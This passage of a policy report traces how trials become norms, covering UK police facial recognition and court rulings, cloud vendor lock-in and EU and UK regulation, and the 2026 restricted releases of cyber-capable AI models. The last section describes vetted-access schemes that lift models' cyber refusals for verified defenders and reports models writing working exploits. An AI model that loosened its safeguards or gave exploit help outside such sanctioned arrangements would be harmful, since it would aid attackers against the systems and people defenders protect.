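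Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice, once while shopping and once at a defence exhibition. He sued, lost in 2019 and appealed. Between May 2017 and April 2019, the Court of Appeal noted, the force had used the system about 50 times and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. In August 2020 the court ruled unanimously against the force on three points:

- Nothing told officers clearly where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, so the law left them too much discretion.
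- The force's assessment of the risks to people's data was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that they had seen no clear evidence that it was.

The court rejected Bridges's argument that the system was disproportionate. It weighed the system's potentially great benefits against the effect on Bridges alone, which was minor. When a system harms half a million people very slightly, a court that compares its benefits with the harm to just one of them will nearly always find it proportionate.

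The ruling therefore set out how the police could make the practice lawful, and South Wales Police did not appeal. It paused live deployments, which it had not done after 2,297 false matches, wrote clearer rules and joined the Met in the laboratory tests. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) announced the results. By 2023 the cameras were back in use.

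### Expansion since 2023

The tests addressed the court's question about bias. At some thresholds, differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant, so fairness depends partly on the threshold an operator chooses. The Met says it never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64.

In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). None of the ten led to an arrest, and officers spoke to six of the people for less than five minutes each. At the laboratory's rate of 0.017%, three million faces would have produced about 510 false alerts. The higher threshold probably explains much of the difference. It must also make the system miss more wanted people, but nobody knows how many.

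The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people by chance about 5% of the time. If 30% were, it would happen about once in 600 times. Black people make up roughly 14% of London's population, though the share may be much higher where the Met uses its cameras. Unless the crowds were about half black, chance is a poor explanation. The cause may be the watchlist rather than the software, because a list with many black faces gives black passers-by more chances of a false match.

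The number of arrests per face scanned varies a good deal. *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, from Biometric Update, gives figures for Westminster, in central London, which overlap with the Met's annual total. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) covers the Met's six-month trial in Croydon of cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) describes a separate London trial by British Transport Police, who police the railways.

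| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 32 |
| Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | about 15 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 37 |
| British Transport Police, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Arrest figures also don't measure everything police now use the system for. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some people are on watchlists because a court has restricted what they may do. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Checking on such people may be a good use of the technology, but it goes well beyond catching fugitives.

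In February 2024 the cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy but lost in April 2026. The High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) found that the policy had the clear limits that were missing in South Wales. The policy allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be nearby.

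The judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology. The claimants had not asked whether the Met's use was proportionate, and the court declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the subject speculation (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, drew a much broader conclusion, saying the question was no longer whether to use the technology but "why we would choose not to" (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). Thompson intends to appeal.

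*Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), in the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest, reports that in October the Met announced permanent cameras, previously only speculative, for Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, from December 2026. In November the force began a six-month pilot in which 100 officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and search a million custody photographs, according to the newsletter's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026).

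Legislation has lagged well behind adoption. On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that broke the rules. The announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), also mentioned £11 million already spent on tripling the number of camera vans. Two weeks later the bill had not gone to Parliament. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees such systems, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how it would define necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a given use worked.

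### Free trials and city bans in the United States

American police often adopted facial recognition without a public trial. Clearview AI, a company that had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, gave free trials to individual officers, who could start searching without their department buying anything. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that employees of more than 1,800 public agencies had used or tested the product by February 2020, in many cases without their leaders' knowledge. Nobody had to publish an error rate, so there were no poor results that might have discouraged adoption. The free trials were pilots only in a loose sense, since they were meant to win customers rather than measure harm.

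The best-documented harm in the United States came from retrospective searches. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams and held him for about 30 hours after software matched a blurred image of a shoplifter to his driving licence photograph. In 2023 the same force wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests nationwide. The true number is probably higher, because suspects may never learn that police used facial recognition to identify them.

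Large databases make these errors more likely. Suppose software matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search of a million photographs will turn up one stranger on average, and that person will look a lot like the suspect. A witness or detective who compares the faces may easily accept the match. The Met's phone pilot has the same problem, although an officer can check the person's identity on the spot before making an arrest.

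Some American cities banned police use of facial recognition early. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using it, and Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed. These bans disrupted little police work because the cities' police barely relied on the software yet.

Lawmakers soon loosened other bans. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council allowed it again for investigating violent crime. From July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without specific approval from the state legislature. A year later, a new law permitted it for a list of purposes, if the software scored at least 98% in federal tests and the match was not the only ground for an arrest. Both changes came after a rise in murders, when the disadvantages of going without the tool were easier to see than the harm it might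 do. In New Orleans, police use then went beyond the new rules. The *Washington Post* revealed in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts, and the police chief paused them.

Clearview's case also shows that withdrawing a product can be harder than stopping its use. Britain's data regulator fined the company in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview was still fighting the case four years later. It argued that deletion could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

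### The European Union's default ban

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of crimes such as trafficking, or for missing people; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find suspects in serious crimes from a fixed list. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The Act also bans building databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own.

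The Act regulates retrospective searches less strictly than live cameras, although the known wrongful arrests in the United States followed retrospective searches. The stricter rules for live cameras make more sense as protection against mass surveillance than against wrongful arrest, because a live camera scans everyone in view, while a retrospective search looks for one face.

The British practice of sending a van to a crime hotspot to look for everyone on a broad watchlist would probably break the EU rules. In Europe, a force that wants the cameras has to justify them, which is the reverse of Rowley's question. The exceptions could still grow, because lawmakers can add offences to the list and a government that has bought cameras to fight terrorism will have them available for other uses.

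### Had the police already decided?

The trials may only have legitimised a decision that the police had already made, and the events of 2019 and 2020 fit this reading well. The Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use* recounts that the Met told London's ethics panel, while the trials were still running, that it expected "an extremely valuable tool". The judges who first heard the Bridges case recorded that everyone involved wanted guidance on the technology "before it is rolled out nationally", as if the roll-out were certain. The tests that might have given the Met a reason to refuse the technology came after it had adopted it. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) found that the force had published no evaluation of racial or gender bias before its live trials. The National Physical Laboratory's report dates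 the funding for its tests to August 2021, 19 months after the Met announced the adoption.

Police can reply that they repaired the faults the trials exposed. Accuracy has improved greatly. In the Essex study, 64% of the people whose identity officers checked were the wrong person. In 2024–25 there were ten false alerts and 962 arrests, so if each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were wrong. Most of the expansion also came after the laboratory tests.

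The public also supports the cameras, but this is weaker evidence. The Met puts support at 80% to 85% of Londoners, but these figures come from years after the force adopted the cameras, so they can't explain why it did. People may also approve of catching rapists without approving of every use on the list. The government's consultation, summarised in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), found support for a specific law but disagreement about what it should contain.

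Each reading seems right about a different period. The trials did not justify the confidence behind the decision to go operational in 2020, but better software gave the police a much stronger case for expanding after 2023. Neither period produced good evidence about the cameras' effect on crime. The Met reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, but without a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Ten years after the Met's first trial, the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November into whether police technology delivers its intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

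So a pilot can spread without an early success. A determined sponsor can treat a bad result as a fault to fix, and may be right, as the police partly were here. This is easier when the benefit is a named criminal in custody and the harm is that many innocent people each lose a few minutes.

Rowley's remark after the April ruling comes close to defining a norm, a practice that people have to justify refusing. It describes the Met better than the whole country, because the commissioner for biometrics still sees differences in practice between forces. The technology is also less entrenched than its growth suggests. A force can stop using its camera vans, and South Wales Police did so for a time without any obvious collapse in policing. The main obstacle to reversal today is political, since a chief constable who gave up the cameras would have to account for every suspect they might have caught.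 Fixed cameras, and software built into existing camera networks and officers' body-worn video, would also make reversal technically harder.

British Transport Police now face the same choice that the Met and South Wales Police faced in 2020, but with a clearer trial result. Their system scanned over half a million faces and produced one false alert and no arrests. If the force drops the technology, or can say what would have to change before another trial, that will be better evidence that trial results affect adoption than anything from the first decade.

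## Why is it hard to leave a supplier after a trial? The case of cloud computing

A police force can stop using its camera vans and go back to ordinary patrols. It is harder for a bank to move its systems back out of Amazon's data centres, because it may have sold its own machines and lost the people who ran them. Although the cloud should be easy to drop by Collingridge's checklist, fewer than 1% of customers switch supplier each year, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the final decision of an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

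### What leaving costs

*Vendor lock-in* is a customer's dependence on one supplier because switching costs are high. In cloud computing those costs have six main sources:

- *Data transfer.* Suppliers usually let customers put data in for nothing and charge them to take it out. The industry calls this charge an *egress fee*.
- *Proprietary services.* Any large supplier can rent out plain computing power, but an application written around one supplier's own database needs rewriting before it can run elsewhere.
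- *Staff skills.* Engineers who know Amazon's tools have to learn Microsoft's.
- *Security certification.* A US federal agency has to approve the security of each system it runs in a cloud, and much of that work starts again with a new supplier. The suppliers need certification too. Some told the US Government Accountability Office that it had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million.
- *Committed spending.* Customers get a discount for promising to spend a certain amount over several years, and they may owe the rest if they leave early.
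- *Software licences.* Microsoft sells software that customers also run on rival clouds. The CMA found that Amazon and Google could pay Microsoft more for some products than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers, so the same application can cost more to run after a move.

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for cloud services. Its spending commitment has expired and its licences can move with it. These are invented but plausible costs of leaving:

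| Cost of leaving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees for transferring about 900 terabytes, at Amazon's usual US list prices | $50,000 |
| Six engineers for a year, to rewrite and test applications | $900,000 |
| Retraining | $150,000 |
| New security approval | $150,000 |
| Paying the old supplier for three months while the new system starts up | $250,000 |
| Total | $1.5 million |

If the company plans five years ahead, moving saves money only when staying would add more than $1.5 million to its costs over that time, or $300,000 a year. Its supplier could therefore charge almost 30% more than an equally good rival without losing the company as a customer.

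The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose the supplier charges no more than its rivals but has worse security, and a serious breach would cost the company $10 million. The company will tolerate an extra 3% chance of a breach every year, since 3% of $10 million is $300,000. Lock-in then leads the company to accept more risk, which is harder to notice than a price rise because it doesn't appear on a bill.

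At the end of a small trial, leaving might cost only $50,000, and the same company would pay that to avoid any extra risk above 0.1% a year. Its tolerance for risk has risen thirtyfold since then, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk or decided to accept more of it.

This is the comparison of *R* with *d* × *T* from the start of the report, except that the company counts only its own part of *d*. If a breach would also cost the company's customers $30 million, total expected harm could reach $1.2 million a year (3% of $40 million) before the company had a financial reason to leave the supplier. A manager who looks only two years ahead would tolerate two and a half times as much expected harm.

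### Bargain first, higher price later

Suppliers know that a locked-in customer is valuable, so they compete to get one. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), describes how firms use introductory offers and price wars to win customers, and later exploit the market power that lock-in gives them.

The customer needn't lose by this. Suppose that serving the company above costs any supplier $1 million a year, and that the winner can charge $1.3 million a year for five years after the first. The winner will collect $1.5 million above its costs in those five years, so rival suppliers should be willing to give up that much at the start. One of them might offer a free first year, worth $1 million, and $500,000 towards the cost of moving in. Over six years the company pays $6.5 million and receives $500,000, for a net cost of $6 million, which is what the service costs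 to provide. As Farrell and Klemperer point out, competition for future captive customers can be even fiercer than ordinary competition.

So a free trial followed by high prices does not prove that anyone has lost out. This argument assumes that several suppliers can make the same offer and that the customer foresees the later price. It also applies much better to prices than to risks, because the company gets the free year but its own customers, whose data may leak, get no discount. In a public body, the argument can fail even for prices, because the officials who accept the free year may have left before their successors have to pay the higher price.

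### How governments and banks moved in

The US government made cloud computing a norm when it had barely tried it. In December 2010 Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, announced a "cloud first" policy. Agencies had to choose a cloud service whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed, and were supposed to justify any decision to stay out. Each agency had three months to name three services to move to the cloud. It had to move one within a year and the other two within 18 months.

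Even so, agencies moved slowly. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that seven large agencies spent only about 2% of their technology budgets on cloud services. An official endorsement with deadlines had led agencies to move a few fairly simple systems, which is some evidence that regulators cannot create dependence merely by approving of something.

The CIA's choice of Amazon probably carried more weight with cautious buyers, who could reason that a supplier good enough for intelligence agencies was good enough for them. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build a cloud for the US intelligence agencies, under a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years. IBM challenged the award and lost in court that October, and the system opened in 2014. It was cut off from the public cloud that a bank or a hospital would use, so the CIA's choice was weaker evidence for those buyers than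 it looked.

Capital One, a large American bank, first experimented with Amazon's cloud in its innovation lab. In October 2015 its chief information officer, Rob Alexander, announced that the bank would cut its data centres from eight to three by 2018, and said it could operate more securely on Amazon's cloud than in its own data centres. It closed the last of the eight in 2020. Each closure saved money but left the bank with fewer data centres of its own to return to if it wanted to leave Amazon.

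Bank supervisors mostly applied their existing rules to cloud computing. American regulators said in 2012 that it was another form of outsourcing, with the usual risks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority wrote in 2016 that it saw "no fundamental reason" why firms could not use cloud services within its rules, and the European Banking Authority followed with recommendations in 2017. The regulators asked each bank to manage its own contract. This was sensible, but it left nobody responsible for considering what would happen if most banks picked the same two or three suppliers.

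The CIA contract and Capital One's migration were commitments rather than pilots in the strict sense, though Capital One had run smaller trials first. Dependence came from later, separate decisions to retire old equipment, which a careful evaluation of the first experiment would not have covered.

### Microsoft's free upgrades

In the summer of 2021, President Biden asked technology companies for help after Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies through a routine software update from the company SolarWinds. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised $150 million in technical services. Renee Dudley of ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft gave federal customers a free, limited-time upgrade to its most expensive licence package, which included advanced security products, and sent consultants to install them. When the free period ended, an agency could either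 pay for the more expensive subscription or remove tools its security now relied on.

Former Microsoft employees told Dudley that the company had designed the offer to have this effect. They expected that agencies would find the products too costly and disruptive to replace once they were in place, and that rival security firms would lose business. Lawyers she consulted thought the arrangement might have conflicted with rules on competition and on gifts to the government.

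Microsoft rejected this account. Steve Faehl, a security leader in its federal business, said the company's only aim had been to meet an urgent request from the administration while foreign states were constantly attacking federal agencies. He said agencies were not obliged to buy the licences afterwards and remained free to use other suppliers.

Both accounts can be true, since an agency that is free to leave is still locked in if it would have to pay to do so. The need for better security was also real. In June 2023 the State Department discovered that hackers linked to China were reading officials' email in Microsoft's cloud. It noticed because it was paying for the more expensive licence, which included more detailed activity records. An agency on the cheaper licence would probably have missed the intrusion. Critics responded that a supplier shouldn't charge extra for the records needed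 to detect its own failures, and Microsoft soon made more of them available at no extra charge.

Under the bargain model, the free period might have been fair payment for the later price if several firms had been able to make a similar offer. But Microsoft was upgrading software that the agencies already used, an advantage that smaller security firms lacked. Still, Biden had ordered all agencies to tighten their security that May, so much of the buying would probably have happened anyway.

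### When the supplier fails

In March 2019 a former Amazon employee, Paige Thompson, got into Capital One's cloud systems through a badly configured firewall. She copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, including about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. The bank found out in July from an outsider's tip. The OCC fined Capital One $80 million in 2020, partly because it had not set up effective ways to assess risk before moving major operations to the cloud.

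Capital One finished its migration anyway, a little over a year after it announced the breach. This suggests that the bank tolerated the risk, but the evidence isn't clear, because the mistake was largely its own and it could have made the same one with another supplier or in its own data centre. Even so, four years of smooth running had not exposed the failure in risk assessment, which the OCC dated to about 2015.

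The 2023 email break-in is a better test because the supplier was at fault. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key and used it to forge access to the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Federal agencies kept using Microsoft despite these severe findings. They may have judged that its rivals were no safer, but they also had years of files, training and contracts to consider.

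Outages show the concentration more plainly. On 20 October 2025 two automated programs at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia interfered with each other while updating the internet addresses of a database service. One applied an out-of-date plan, which the other then deleted, leaving the service without an address. Amazon repaired the fault in about three hours, but so many of its other services relied on the database that full recovery took about 15. The monitoring site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of trouble. Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority had problems. Nine days later a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud for much of a day.

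Few customers seem to have left. Amazon's cloud revenue was 24% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, although much of that growth came from demand for AI. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told critics that a global messaging service had no realistic alternative to a handful of giant suppliers. Her complaint was about the whole market, since switching from Amazon to Microsoft would have spared Signal Amazon's outage but exposed it to Microsoft's.

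Three months earlier, the CMA had reported that British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and that their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. For basic infrastructure, Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of sales in the UK and the rest of the European Economic Area, while third-placed Google had between 5% and 10%. Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. As an illustration, the regulator calculated that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It also found that discounts for committed spending were not harming competition in their current form, and neither were the free credits that suppliers give new customers.

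ITPro's *'Misses the mark'* reported that both companies rejected the findings. They had a point about the switching rate, at least, since a rate below 1% could mean that customers were trapped or that they were content. But the high returns suggest that contentment is not the whole explanation, as do the many customers who told the regulator that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

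### Are cloud customers safer?

Many organisations are safer in the cloud than they were before. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, the email software that Microsoft's customers ran on their own machines. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that at least 30,000 American organisations were hacked, many of them small businesses and local governments that could not install the fix in time. Customers of Microsoft's cloud email were unaffected. The 2023 break-in affected far fewer organisations, 22 in all, though the attackers picked their targets and the stolen key could have opened many more mailboxes.

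Moving fast is sometimes justified, as it was in Ukraine. A week before the Russian invasion of February 2022, its parliament changed the law so that public bodies could keep data in foreign clouds. Over the following months, Amazon helped to move more than 10 petabytes of data out of the country. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, transferred 270 applications and 4 petabytes of customer data in under 45 days. Missiles could have hit the data centres during a cautious pilot with a two-year evaluation.

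Every customer can become safer while the system as a whole becomes more fragile. Suppose 100 banks run their own computers, and each is down for 20 hours a year, at random times. They all move to one cloud, which is down for only five hours a year, so each bank's downtime falls by three-quarters. But before the move, a shopper whose card didn't work could usually pay with another bank's card. Now no card works during those five hours. No single bank has reason to count the harm from this correlated failure, so regulators can be right to worry about a move that makes sense for each bank.

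### Making exit cheaper by law

Financial regulators have started to supervise the suppliers as well as the banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to have exit plans for services that support critical functions. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies, make recommendations, and charge those that don't cooperate a daily penalty of up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using a supplier. The harder it is for banks to leave, the less credible that threat is, so supervision still depends on low switching costs.

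Britain has had similar rules since January 2025, but they bind only the suppliers that the Treasury designates. The Treasury had designated none when Amazon's cloud failed that October, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why. In January 2026 the committee called on ministers to designate the major cloud and AI suppliers.

The EU's Data Act aims to reduce switching costs. Since September 2025, it has required cloud suppliers to remove "commercial, technical, contractual and organisational obstacles" to leaving, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Customers have to give no more than two months' notice, and the supplier must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, according to PYMNTS. As of 5 December 2026, suppliers could still charge for the costs of a switch, but from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing for it, according to the European Parliament's summary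 of the law.

Many of the costs of switching will remain after the EU Data Act's ban on switching fees takes effect. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists the engineers who test and reconnect applications, the double bills during a move, and the features that customers must rebuild because the new supplier has no equivalent. Suppliers can still charge transfer fees to customers who use two clouds side by side, but only at cost. They may also charge proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, as Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* points out, and some may use these to make up for the lost fees. Article 29, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, is one of the Act's more useful rules for customers starting a trial, because it requires suppliers to tell them which services would be very costly or impossible to switch.

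Some of these duties may end up covering fewer services. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would exempt custom-made services under contracts from before 12 September 2025, apart from basic infrastructure. The ban on switching charges would still apply to them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. National governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but have not yet agreed a final text with the Parliament. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions in the Parliament's largest political group interrupted the talks.

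An inquiry by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, recommended that it consider placing Amazon and Microsoft under its strictest digital rules. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary changes, which its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out. Customers leaving either company get at least 180 days of free data transfer, even if they move only one service, and both companies agreed to connect their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA saw no real progress on Microsoft's licences, so it opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, with a decision due by 13 February 2027.

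After six months, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Microsoft had both dropped the fees and begun building the connections. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage user logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. In November, the CMA asked developers how easily they could switch, with replies due on 3 December, according to *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (EconoTimes, 2026). The CMA will look at the issue again in spring 2027.

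Abolishing transfer fees alone will probably not change much. In the example above, it reduces the cost of leaving from $1.5 million to $1.45 million, and the extra annual cost that the company will tolerate from $300,000 to $290,000. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all announced in early 2024 that customers could leave without paying these fees, with conditions, but customers did not leave in large numbers. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls for lawmakers to tackle the bundling of products. The CMA found that fees matter more to small customers and to those with unusually large stores of data.

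Reducing engineering costs would help far more. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat. If they halved the $900,000 cost of rewriting applications, the company would tolerate only $210,000 a year. Agents that can translate one supplier's code into another's may help companies leave more than the Data Act does, although a company that relies on an agent for this also depends on the agent's supplier.

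### Customers who left

Some customers have left their cloud suppliers, and a few have published accounts of the move. Between 2015 and 2016, Dropbox, which stores files for hundreds of millions of people, moved most of its users' data from Amazon to its own machines. When it went public in 2018, it reported that the change had reduced its operating costs by $74.6 million over two years.

The software company 37signals spent $3.2 million on cloud services in 2022. It bought about $700,000 worth of servers, moved its main applications within about six months in 2023, and cut its annual cloud bill to $1.3 million by late 2024. It then needed another $1.5 million of equipment to move its stored files. Amazon waived about $250,000 in transfer fees. Its co-founder David Heinemeier Hansson expected 37signals to save more than $10 million in total over five years.

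These cases show that a company can leave, but they don't reliably show how much an ordinary company would save. Both firms have excellent engineers and fairly steady workloads, which are well suited to machines a company owns. Also, firms that tried to leave and failed have little reason to write about it.

The insurer GEICO is more like the regulated users. After it had spent roughly a decade moving to the cloud, its engineering managers said that costs had risen two and a half times and reliability had fallen. They set out to move much of the work back, and planned for this to take years.

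In 2020 the CIA took a cheaper course by awarding its next cloud contract to five companies, including Amazon, which can compete for each piece of work. The agency keeps what it has built and can place new systems with other suppliers. Most private customers with several suppliers benefit less from having them, since the CMA found that even large customers generally concentrate their spending on one supplier.

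Even just keeping a copy of the data with another supplier can be valuable. In May 2024 an error at Google deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, along with the duplicate that was supposed to protect it. Members could not see their accounts for about a week. Backups held with another supplier helped the fund rebuild.

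## How did restricted trials of cyber-capable AI models spread in 2026?

Cyber-capable models, which can find and exploit software flaws at least as well as skilled specialists, reached some large banks within a week of Anthropic launching Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. On 13 April, Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon told analysts "We have the model" and said the bank had begun using it for defence, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. By comparison, Capital One needed about five years to move out of its own data centres.

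Trials like this one could lead to two norms. *Defensive use* would require organisations to search their own software for flaws with cyber-capable models before attackers do. *Vetted release* would require AI companies to give each new cyber-capable model to approved defenders before anyone else gets it. Project Glasswing promoted both norms, but they can conflict. A hospital that has to defend itself with the best model needs access soon, and vetted release may make it wait.

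### Why the same skill serves attackers

To fix a flaw in a program, a defender has to find it, confirm that it can be exploited, and then write and test a correction, called a *patch*. An attacker needs only the first two steps. The model does the same work in those steps for both, and often nothing in the request shows who owns the system. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, even though much of it is legitimate.

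Defenders have some advantages. They can search their code before releasing it, and a single patch protects everyone who installs it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let criminals run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed it.

But attackers can also study a patch to learn what was wrong with the old version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. An organisation that installs updates once a month is relying on attackers to take much longer.

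### From invitations to applications

Access widened in steps, interrupted by a US government suspension in June:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| A week later | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders, in larger numbers than Glasswing |
| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
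| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| Late August | Anthropic opens scanning with Mythos 5 | Corporate security teams |
| 6 October | Anthropic starts three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who apply and qualify |
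| 10 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public (Fable 5.2) and vetted users (Mythos 5.2) |
| 30 November | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud for the US government | Verified public-sector security teams |

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks who users are and then relaxes the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refuses to build a working demonstration of a known flaw. At the second level, verified defenders can get such a demonstration for use on systems they have permission to test. At the third, GPT-5.5-Cyber also helps approved teams run simulated attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

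Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement in June. Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards lifted. Vetted release with no public version therefore lasted 63 days, less than the 90 days that researchers normally give developers to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A developer who learned of a flaw from Glasswing in its first week could still have been within that deadline when Fable 5 came out.

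More organisations probably now have access than the 200 or so in Glasswing, because anyone who qualifies can apply. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* that the August expansion required human review. Life scientists, as well as people working in software security, can now apply to use the latest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In June, the company thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

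### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic sensibly withheld most details until users had installed the patches, but it did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

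The evidence is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
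|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports known to be patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch nearly tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and completed about three known patches a day. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. The true backlog is smaller than 4,458, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check are false alarms.

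Anthropic did not make the software worse by finding flaws that already existed. But a list of thousands of unpatched flaws is dangerous if it leaks. Anthropic publishes only coded fingerprints of the flaws until the deadline for each has passed, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

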